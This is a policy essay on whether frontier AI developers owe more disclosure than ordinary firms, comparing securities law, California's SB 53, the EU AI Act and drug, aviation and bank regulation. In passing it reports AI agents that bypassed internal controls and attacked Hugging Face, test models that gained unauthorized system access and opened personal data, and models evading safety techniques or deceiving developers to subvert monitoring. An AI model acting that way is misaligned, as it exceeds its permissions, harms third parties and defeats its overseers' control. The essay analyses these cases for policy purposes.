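# The case that frontier AI firms owe no more disclosure than other companies

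## What AI developers keep secret and what the claim of equal treatment says

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, and xAI and Meta usually count as well. These companies sell access to some of their models but keep secret much about how they built them, what the newest ones can do, how their own staff use them, and sometimes what went wrong. Most companies keep similar secrets, and the law generally lets them. The parity claim is that frontier developers owe no more disclosure than other companies. Opponents think frontier AI is dangerous enough, or gives its owner enough power, that outsiders have a right to know more.

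Both camps tend to argue about "transparency" in general, which hides most of what they disagree about. A developer could report every accident publicly and keep its training methods secret, or do the reverse. It could also tell a government office in confidence what it would never publish. So it helps to distinguish what is disclosed and to whom before turning to the claim of equal treatment.

### Four kinds of secret

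The oldest kind covers methods and weights. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs improve. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Helen Toner leads a technology policy center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) wrote that a leading model's weights probably fill a file of several terabytes, and that whoever copies it gets the model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop it. Methods are much easier to take. A valuable training technique may fit in one sentence, and it often leaves the company when an employee who knows it changes jobs. Some developers release open-weight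 models, whose weights anyone can download, but they usually still keep the data and methods secret.

Lawyers call information like this a trade secret. Under US federal law, quoted in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* (Villasenor, 2025), information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The owner does not have to register a trade secret, and the protection has no fixed end. A patent, by contrast, gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in exchange for publishing the invention.

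A rival can also learn from a model without breaking into the developer's systems. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way. Disputes arise when a competitor does it in violation of the developer's terms of service. According to Toner, Anthropic detected more than 16 million interactions, through over 24,000 accounts, that it judged to be distillation attempts by three Chinese companies. Distillation supplies training data, which shortens part of the work, but it cannot reproduce a model outright. It also requires access to the stronger model, so a company has one ordinary commercial reason not to sell its best model.

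Developers can also keep secret what their unreleased models can do, since every model spends some time inside the company before customers see it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimated that the general gap between internal use and public release was about two months in early 2026. It may have widened since. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than anything they have released.

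Outsiders know mostly what the developer has chosen to show about such models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a chart of the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI had just done the same, though Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs rarely share this kind of data. The charts end with three internal models from August, September and November 2026, none of them on sale. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 drew attention to the November model, which scores well above Anthropic's best released model, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Safe Superintelligence, a developer started by one of OpenAI's founders, has never released a model, and the America First Policy Institute says the US government has no visibility into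 the company at all.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the model is ever released. Some writers define it more narrowly. The safety organization Apollo Research, for example, counted only systems that nobody outside the developer can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, objected that this leaves out too much, because a model that customers can also buy may be writing the training code for its own successor. They think the definition should depend on how sensitive the work is.

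The internal use of AI that worries people most is AI research. Research acceleration is the increase in the speed of AI research that comes from using AI to do it. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and that had unusual access to Anthropic's staff and data in the autumn of 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The public cannot narrow that wide range, because most of the evidence METR had found most informative is redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic made these redactions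 on the ground that the evidence could speed up other developers.

The same episode offers a rare chance to compare a public statement with a confidential one. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speedup from AI as considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the confidential version was less certain, with a central estimate just under twofold and an acknowledgment that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was not false, but it would have left readers more confident than the company was. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early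 warning threshold.

Anthropic has since disclosed more than most developers. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A single number for research speed gives a rival little to copy. But much of the evidence behind that number describes how the company works, so publishing evidence of acceleration could also reveal some of its methods.

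The last kind of secret is dangerous incidents. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety events to unreleased models, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR briefly and independently investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in that case. Incidents don't fit the definition of a trade secret well, because a competitor gains little from learning that someone else's model attacked a third company. Developers keep quiet about them more to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Technical details are an exception, since they could show an attacker what to try.

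### Who might be told

Once information is published, everyone can read it, including rivals and foreign governments, and nobody can take it back. Citizens need published information to judge for themselves a developer or a government's handling of one.

Investors want to know anything that affects the value of their shares. The founder of a private company can brief a few of them in confidence. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, as Anthropic did in November 2026, anything it tells its shareholders is, for most purposes, public.

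Customers mainly need to know what the product does, how it fails and what happens to their data. A contract can require them to keep this information confidential. The case for telling them about a model that is not for sale is weaker, unless the developer's own use of that model puts customers' systems at risk.

Developers can tell a regulator much more if it has a duty to keep the information confidential, though its staff could still leak the information or someone could hack its computers. Independent auditors could also receive such information. Toner suggests that they could work on the developer's premises under a non-disclosure agreement, so that the most sensitive material never leaves the building. In a similar arrangement, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents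 that the companies use internally.

Most proposals combine public and confidential disclosure. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds the same division in the safety commitments that developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favor confidential disclosure, which cannot create public trust by itself. The public would have to trust the regulator as well as the company.

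### What the parity claim says

The claim of equal treatment is that a frontier developer owes any given recipient a particular fact only if another company in a comparable position would owe it too. What this requires depends mostly on the meaning of "comparable", which people use in two ways.

On the ordinary-business reading, a frontier developer has the same disclosure duties as any other business. It must not defraud its investors or lie to its customers, and it must comply with court orders and file what every company of its size and type files. It may keep everything else private, as a furniture maker or a software company may.

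On the comparable-hazard reading, an AI developer owes the same disclosure as businesses that pose similar hazards, such as drug companies, chemical plants or aircraft makers. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) uses the example of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which are not exempt from oversight just because they sell nothing to the public. Someone could fully accept this reading and support strict reporting rules.

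The two readings are easy to confuse. Parity is attractive because of the principle that the law should treat like cases alike, and that principle supports the comparable-hazard reading. To conclude that developers have no special duties, a defender needs either the ordinary-business reading or the further premise that frontier AI is no more hazardous than furniture or accounting software. That premise may be right for some models and wrong for others. The companies hold much of the evidence that would settle it, such as test results for unreleased models and records of incidents, so a defender who relies on comparable hazard has to explain how outsiders could make the comparison.

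It also matters whether the duty is legal or moral. The parity claim already has exceptions as a description of the law. Maheshwari and colleagues point to rules in California, New York and the European Union that specifically address the risks of developers' internal AI use. Defenders can reply that the law should not include such rules. They can also make the moral claim that a company does nothing wrong by keeping quiet wherever the law allows it, which could be false even if no law required disclosure. Companies disagree about this. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has called for legislation that would require risk assessments and place independent evaluators inside developers. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes steps the company has taken without waiting for a law, though volunteering information does not amount to admitting a duty to give it.

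The parity claim draws on five arguments, and a person can accept some of them without the others:

- Companies will spend less on inventing things if they must share the results, a concern that runs through Villasenor's testimony, although he accepts limited confidential disclosure to government.
- A developer's secrets are its property and its statements are its speech, so the state needs a strong reason to take the one or compel the other, as xAI has argued in a lawsuit against a California disclosure law.
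- Whatever American developers reveal, competitors in China and elsewhere will read.
- A company that obeys laws made by elected governments has all the legitimacy a company needs, and critics who want more disclosure should persuade a legislature.
- No developer could build a decisive lead in secret, because staff move, rivals are close behind and large computing projects are hard to hide.

But secrecy raises concerns about power as much as about accidents. A developer could use a hidden model to speed up its own research, use the results to build a better model, and repeat this until it had an advantage that no rival or government could check. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) raised both concerns, arguing that secret development exposes people to risk without their knowledge or consent and might give labs immense power.

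### A model kept for six months

Suppose a frontier developer finishes a model in January and finds that using it makes the company's AI systems improve three times as fast. The company tells no one. It keeps selling last year's model, which works as advertised, and uses the new one only for research until July. It breaks no contract, and nothing visibly goes wrong.

The example goes beyond what anyone has documented, but not by much. Tripling is the top of METR's range for Anthropic, and six months is about three times the typical gap between internal and public models in early 2026. The tripling in the example is in the models' rate of progress, which can rise less than staff productivity. Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of a fourfold average gain in staff productivity with Mythos Preview, but METR's later estimate of how much faster the models were improving was only about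 half that. People can work much faster and still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

In six months the company does research that would have taken eighteen months at the old speed, and gains a year on a rival that has not sped up. If the rival has quietly doubled its own speed, the gain is six months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Either gain would be large by that standard, but this does not show that the lead would be decisive.

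The company's training methods look like a clear trade secret, but the model's existence and the tripling are separate facts that it might have to disclose. An investor who sold shares in March might feel cheated in July, while a customer got the product in the contract. A regulator might want to know in January, when there was still time to ask how the company was supervising the model, but might have no right to ask. The public would find out when the company chose to announce something. On the ordinary-business reading, the company may not have had to tell anyone about the model before July, except perhaps its investors. On the comparable-hazard reading, what it owed depends on which existing business most resembles a company whose product makes its own successor arrive three times sooner.

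## What other companies must disclose, and what AI developers must disclose already

Under the parity claim, how much frontier developers should disclose depends on what other companies must disclose, which varies widely in the United States. A private software firm files almost nothing. A listed company publishes its accounts and a long description of its risks, and a drug maker that suspects its experimental drug of unexpectedly killing someone has to tell the government within a week. New laws in California and the European Union also give frontier developers some disclosure duties of their own.

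### Private companies

A private company in the US has no general duty to tell the public what it is doing. Most of its specific duties begin when personal data has leaked or the company has said something untrue. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), all 50 states require businesses to notify people after certain kinds of data breach, and federal statutes add duties for healthcare and finance. The duty to notify generally falls on the business that held the data, so if one company's software breaks into another company's computers, the second company has to notify the people affected.

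The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims. Merken and Scarcella explain that this could apply to a developer that hides known security weaknesses or describes safeguards that turn out not to work. Omissions are harder to punish because they usually count as deceptive only if they make something else the company said or implied misleading. So a developer that publishes a detailed safety policy gives the commission more claims to challenge than one that publishes nothing.

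Even if "other companies" means ordinary businesses, such as a furniture maker, they must report some hazards. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it to a federal commission, normally within 24 hours, even if nobody has been hurt. In 2023 the exercise-machine company Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million, partly for reporting a treadmill hazard too late. The commission has to consult the manufacturer before it publishes most information about a named product, so much of what it receives stays private. The act probably doesn't cover AI models, which aren't obviously consumer products in the statute's sense. Even the most lightly regulated manufacturers therefore have a reporting duty that AI developers probably lack under general law.

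### Companies that sell shares to the public

A company that wants to list its shares must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing its business, finances, management and main risks. It must then file annual and quarterly reports, and shorter reports when certain events happen. For example, it must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

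In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both the event's probability and its size.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion sees a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost other people $10 trillion, an expected cost to them of $100 billion. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion, and it would be no larger if the accident were ten times as bad. Even $10 billion is probably material, so the company would have to mention the risk. But a company writing for investors doesn't need to distinguish an accident that would bankrupt it from one that would also do enormous damage to everyone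 else.

Materiality also depends on the size of the company. Frontier AI is nearly all of Anthropic's business, while Alphabet, Google's parent, earns most of its money from advertising. The same incident, or the same jump in research speed, could be material to Anthropic's shareholders but too small to matter to Alphabet's.

A listed company also does not have to announce every material fact as soon as it learns it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the SEC's rule against misleading statements. A company must disclose information when an SEC form requires it, when silence would make an earlier statement misleading, or when the company wants to trade its own shares while knowing something important that investors do not.

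### Anthropic's prospectus

These rules applied to a frontier developer when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that risk factors filled 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted almost 70,000 words in the risk section, making it more than four times as long as Meta's. Length alone is weak evidence of candor, though. Companies going public commonly list a great many risks, according to Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They have reason to do so, because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue. The filing's cover also carries the standard notice that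 the SEC has not judged whether it is accurate.

Some of the warnings are nonetheless unusual. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Much of the loss would then fall on people who own no shares.

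Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down the danger. He noted that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats making AI behave as intended as a mundane problem. This is partly because the form requires companies to describe what makes their shares risky, and Anthropic did so. In the passages that Ortutay quotes, if models improve faster than Anthropic can make them safe, the consequences it lists are regulation, damage to its reputation and harm to its business.

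The statements about AI that builds its successors are more informative. Anthropic said that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. If a model used this way were misaligned, meaning it pursued something other than what its developers intended, it could undermine that research or introduce flaws into the training of later models. The company added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so it may become less able to measure their alignment.

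In Mowshowitz's interpretation, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is also the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. But *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company told investors it did not expect to be able to let Claude, its AI model, safely design and build successive generations without meaningful human supervision or understanding. An investor could learn from these statements that Anthropic's commercial success depends on automating most of a process that it considers unsafe to automate entirely.

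Anthropic revised the most revealing part of its filing, on AI-driven research acceleration, twice in fifteen days. Its safety policy sets a threshold for such acceleration, which is met if the company observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, AI plausibly accounts for much of the difference, and the trend looks likely to produce still greater acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of the filing. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covered that amendment mainly for its financial results. On November 10 Anthropic told investors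 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

This is good evidence for the defenders of ordinary disclosure. Securities law does not mention research acceleration, but a company preparing to sell shares faces liability for leaving important facts out of its registration statement, and Anthropic disclosed that it had crossed one of its own most important safety thresholds. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so a person who followed only its safety publications could have missed the news. In documentation dated one day before the disclosure, Anthropic said it did not consider Mythos 5.2, its newest model, to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's trajectory.

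As Zinner points out, Anthropic gave investors its conclusion without saying which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also redacted its forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's public assessment. The conclusion alone may be enough for a shareholder, because it suggests that both the business and its risks are growing. But someone who wants to know whether the company can still supervise its own research needs the evidence behind it.

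In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to additional private material and concluded that it did not adequately support that claim. Ordinary investor disclosure rules don't require a company to commission such a review or to give the reviewer private material. Anthropic has also volunteered figures that no disclosure form requires. In *When AI builds itself*, it reported an eightfold rise in the code each engineer produces, and cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

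Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation adds only a limited duty to disclose. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and its stated public purpose. But Delaware law requires the company to report on its public benefit only to its shareholders, at least every two years, and the other people affected cannot sue to enforce the directors' duty.

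### Drugs, aircraft and banks

Under the comparable-hazard reading, the relevant companies are those whose failures can kill strangers or bring down other businesses. They disclose much more, though mostly to the government.

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory data, information about how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. If it suspects that the drug caused an unexpected serious reaction, it must tell the FDA within fifteen days, or within seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. The public gets less information and gets it later. The company must register most trials after the earliest phase on a government website and generally post the results within a year of collecting the main data, although it can delay posting for a drug that the FDA has not yet approved. The manufacturing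 process stays secret, and the FDA normally won't confirm that a company is testing an unapproved drug unless the company has already made this public.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly the aircraft. Afterwards, the maker must report certain failures and defects, such as fires and flight-control malfunctions, normally within 24 hours of confirming them. If the FAA finds that a defect makes a type of aircraft unsafe, it publishes an order that every operator must follow. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings about accidents. Detailed engineering drawings and much of the test data remain confidential.

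The system depends on the manufacturer telling the truth. In a 2021 agreement that deferred a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. By then two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA already had the legal authority to ask about the software when the pilots deceived it.

Banks publish financial data every quarter, but their supervisors see far more. Examiners read loan files and internal documents, interview managers and grade the bank's condition. The grade is secret, and even the bank may not reveal it, partly because a bad grade could cause a bank run. Banks must also notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. Confidential supervision can still fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its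 supervisors, which the public learned about only when the Federal Reserve later published a review. The supervisors had known about many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

In all three industries, companies keep their valuable methods from competitors, while a specialist agency learns about dangers early, often before anyone has been hurt. None of these companies has to publish the equivalent of model weights. The comparisons don't support critics who demand that AI developers release their methods, or developers who cite trade secrets as a reason to tell the government nothing.

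Defenders of parity can object that these industries face their rules because of harm they caused. In 1938 the US began to require evidence that a new drug was safe before it could be sold, a year after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people. Frontier AI has caused no comparable disaster, and regulators do not yet know what to measure. This is a serious objection to copying the FDA's power to keep a product off the market, but a weaker one to requiring incident reports, because without them regulators will find it hard to learn how often things go wrong.

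### The duties written for AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), it reflects a concern that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, but it requires them to disclose evidence about those practices and gives the state some means of checking.

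SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its fuller duties apply to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is easy to apply, but a company that learns to train dangerous models more efficiently could stay below it. The revenue threshold exempts small companies from the fuller duties, but it could also exempt a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

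Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles risks from its internal use of models. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come through weapons assistance, certain autonomous crimes and cyberattacks, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

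The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This duty is important because it applies even before a product is released, but it gives the state only a summary of the company's own assessment, with no right to examine the model.

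The developer must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
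- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. A theft of model weights that hurts nobody does not meet the definition, even though it could matter more for national security than anything else on the list.

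Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. So the company makes the first decision about what counts as a trade secret, and usually nobody outside checks that decision. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects certain employees who report dangers.

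New York's RAISE Act follows California's model but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and creates a dedicated office in the state's financial regulator. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also adopted a framework that Ziosi describes as similar to California's.

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The provider must also give the Commission's AI Office technical documentation on request. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Its signatories promise to send the office a full safety report on each model, of which the public may see only a summary.

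| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Revenue threshold for the fuller duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
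| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The fines differ greatly in size. Rijo reports Anthropic revenue of about $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Three percent of its revenue for the first nine months of the year would be about $1 billion.

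The European law is weaker on models that never leave the company. It applies to models on the EU market and exempts research and development before that point. Its preamble also suggests that a provider's own model is exempt if the company uses it only internally, the use is not essential to a product or service for others, and it does not affect people's rights. A company could argue that a research model meets these conditions until it goes on sale. California requires less information but covers the period before release, which matters more here.

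Among other rules, California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. No federal statute imposes comparable duties on frontier developers in general, but Merken and Scarcella describe a proposed federal law that would require AI companies to report dangerous AI behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Merken and Scarcella used the case to examine what American law would have required the company to disclose, which was surprisingly little.

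State breach laws would apply if the agents had exposed protected personal data, but the duty to notify people would fall mainly on Hugging Face. The SEC's four-day rule covers public companies, and OpenAI was private. The rule might not apply even to a listed developer, because it defines a cybersecurity incident as one that endangers the company's own systems or the information in them, and an agent that breaks out and attacks someone else may not do that. If it did, the company would have to disclose the incident only if it found it material to its shareholders. The Federal Trade Commission could act if OpenAI had misrepresented its safeguards, and the Justice Department could try to show that the company had recklessly allowed a crime. Either action could lead to punishment later, but neither agency's powers required OpenAI to announce anything in July.

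SB 53 comes closest to requiring a report. Because the episode caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, it could qualify only as the fourth kind of critical safety incident. Agents that bypass internal controls seem to fit, but it is unclear whether they deceived OpenAI or simply found a way through, which the law treats differently, and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. A cautious company would report it, but one that wanted to stay quiet would have a respectable legal argument. Outsiders might never learn which the company chose, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law.

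Anthropic had a similar experience, disclosing in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, according to Mills, a model found a password, gained administrator access, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. This is reassuring about the models' goals, but it also makes the fourth category harder to apply, since a model can do real damage while carrying out its assigned task in a badly contained test.

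So the public knows about these events largely because the companies chose to announce them or because another company noticed an attack on its systems. An aircraft maker with a comparable control failure would have had to report it to the FAA within about a day.

### What equal treatment requires

If AI developers are treated as ordinary businesses, what they must disclose depends largely on how they raise money. The company that kept its best model secret from January to July while its rate of progress tripled would not have to tell anyone about the tripling if it were private, as long as it did not mislead people who buy its shares. If it were listed, it would have to update its risk factors each quarter for material changes, so its spring filing might include a general sentence about faster research. It also could not buy back its shares in March while keeping a material breakthrough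 from the sellers. Safe Superintelligence, which sells no models and has no listed shares, would have to disclose almost nothing to the public, however dangerous its research.

Defenders can accept this result, because investor disclosure exists to protect investors. But they cannot then cite Anthropic's prospectus as evidence that ordinary law keeps the public informed about frontier AI, since the law did so in this one case because Anthropic wanted to list its shares that autumn. Applied strictly, this reading would also remove the special duties in SB 53. A defender who wants to keep incident reports has to explain why, perhaps by noting that even furniture makers report dangerous defects.

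If frontier AI is about as dangerous as these industries, the comparable-hazard reading implies that American developers currently owe too little disclosure. SB 53 requires no approval before release and puts no examiner inside the company. It lets the developer choose how to assess its models, what to redact and how often to report on internal use. But this reading does not support forcing developers to publish weights or training methods.

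It also leaves open which industry to copy. Drug and aircraft rules mostly cover a product from testing to use, which suits a model that might help a customer build a weapon. They fit less well when the danger lies in what a company does with a model it never sells. Bank supervision fits that case better, because examiners look at the whole institution. In the example, an examiner could have known about the tripling by February, while the public might not have known until the company announced it.

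## Why secrecy is said to reward innovation

The usual objection to letting outsiders see how a company works is that research is expensive and its results are cheap to copy. If rivals can copy a discovery as soon as a company makes it, the company pays the whole cost of the research but keeps little of the gain, so it spends less on research next time. On this view, a law that forces companies to reveal what they know slows progress, and in the long run the public loses too.

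The argument suits the parity claim because it applies to any company that does research. A defender only has to show that AI developers respond to incentives as other companies do, not that AI is harmless.

### Where the argument comes from

The economist Kenneth Arrow made the classic version of this argument in a 1962 paper on invention. Information costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to reproduce, so anyone who buys it can pass it on and ruin the seller's market. Arrow also noticed that ideas are hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge what an idea is worth until he has heard it, and by then he no longer needs to pay for it.

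Arrow also argued that society gains most when everyone uses a discovery, since an extra copy costs almost nothing, and that an inventor who keeps it exclusive prevents others from using it. He thought that markets would spend too little on research and that governments or other nonprofit bodies should pay for much of it. His paper therefore supports rewarding inventors, but it doesn't show that secrecy is the best reward.

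The US Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974). Harshaw Chemical, a division of Kewanee, began research on synthetic crystals for detecting radiation in 1949. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow one 17 inches across, which nobody else had done. Several employees later left for Bicron, a competitor that grew a 17-inch crystal within about eight months of its founding. Lower courts disagreed about whether federal patent law, which rewards inventors for publishing, left room for state laws that protect secrets.

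In a dispute over what former employees may take to a competitor, the Supreme Court reasoned that trade secret law encourages research that patents do not cover. Without that law, the Court said, companies would spend more on guarding their knowledge, license it to fewer manufacturers and share it only with their most trusted employees. The Court expected few inventors with a clearly patentable invention to choose secrecy, because trade secret law doesn't stop a rival from making the same discovery independently or taking a product apart to see how it works. The Court did not have to decide what a company may withhold from a safety regulator.

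Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argued in a 2008 article that legal protection for trade secrets can lead companies to share more. A company that can sue a thief needs fewer physical precautions and can more safely show its secret to suppliers, partners and possible buyers. This partly solves Arrow's problem of selling an idea, because the buyer can promise confidentiality before hearing it. By the same reasoning, a developer with strong legal protection should be more willing to show its evidence to an auditor, so Lemley's argument supports disclosing information confidentially at least as well as it supports withholding it.

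### A method that saves 30 percent

Suppose a developer spends $200 million to find a training method that cuts the cost of a training run by 30 percent. It plans two runs that would otherwise cost $1 billion each. The method saves $600 million, so the developer comes out $400 million ahead.

Now suppose rivals learn the method immediately. Their costs fall too, so they lower their prices to win customers, and the developer has to match them. If customers get the whole saving, the developer saves $600 million on training, loses $600 million in revenue and never recovers the $200 million it spent on research.

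| What happens to the method | Savings the developer keeps | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| It stays secret for both runs | $600 million | $400 million gain |
| Rivals copy it after the first run | $300 million | $100 million gain |
| Rivals copy it at once | None | $200 million loss |

Research can also fail, which weakens the incentive. If half of such projects succeed, the average saving under complete secrecy is $300 million, still more than the project costs. If rivals copy each method after one run, the average saving falls to $150 million and the company is better off not starting.

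Secrecy has a cost too. If four developers each plan two such runs, a method saves $2.4 billion if all of them use it but only $600 million if one does. If the other three each spend $200 million to find it themselves, the industry spends another $600 million rediscovering it. Once the method exists, copying it is better for everyone except the developer that found it, but developers who expect to be copied may never look for it.

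The last row of the table is an extreme case. Rivals need time to adapt a method to their own systems, and a handful of developers with limited computing power may not compete away the whole saving. If the company is sure the method will work, it breaks even by keeping a third of the $600 million, so a disclosure rule would make this project unprofitable only if it cost the company more than $400 million.

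### Why AI companies rely on trade secrets

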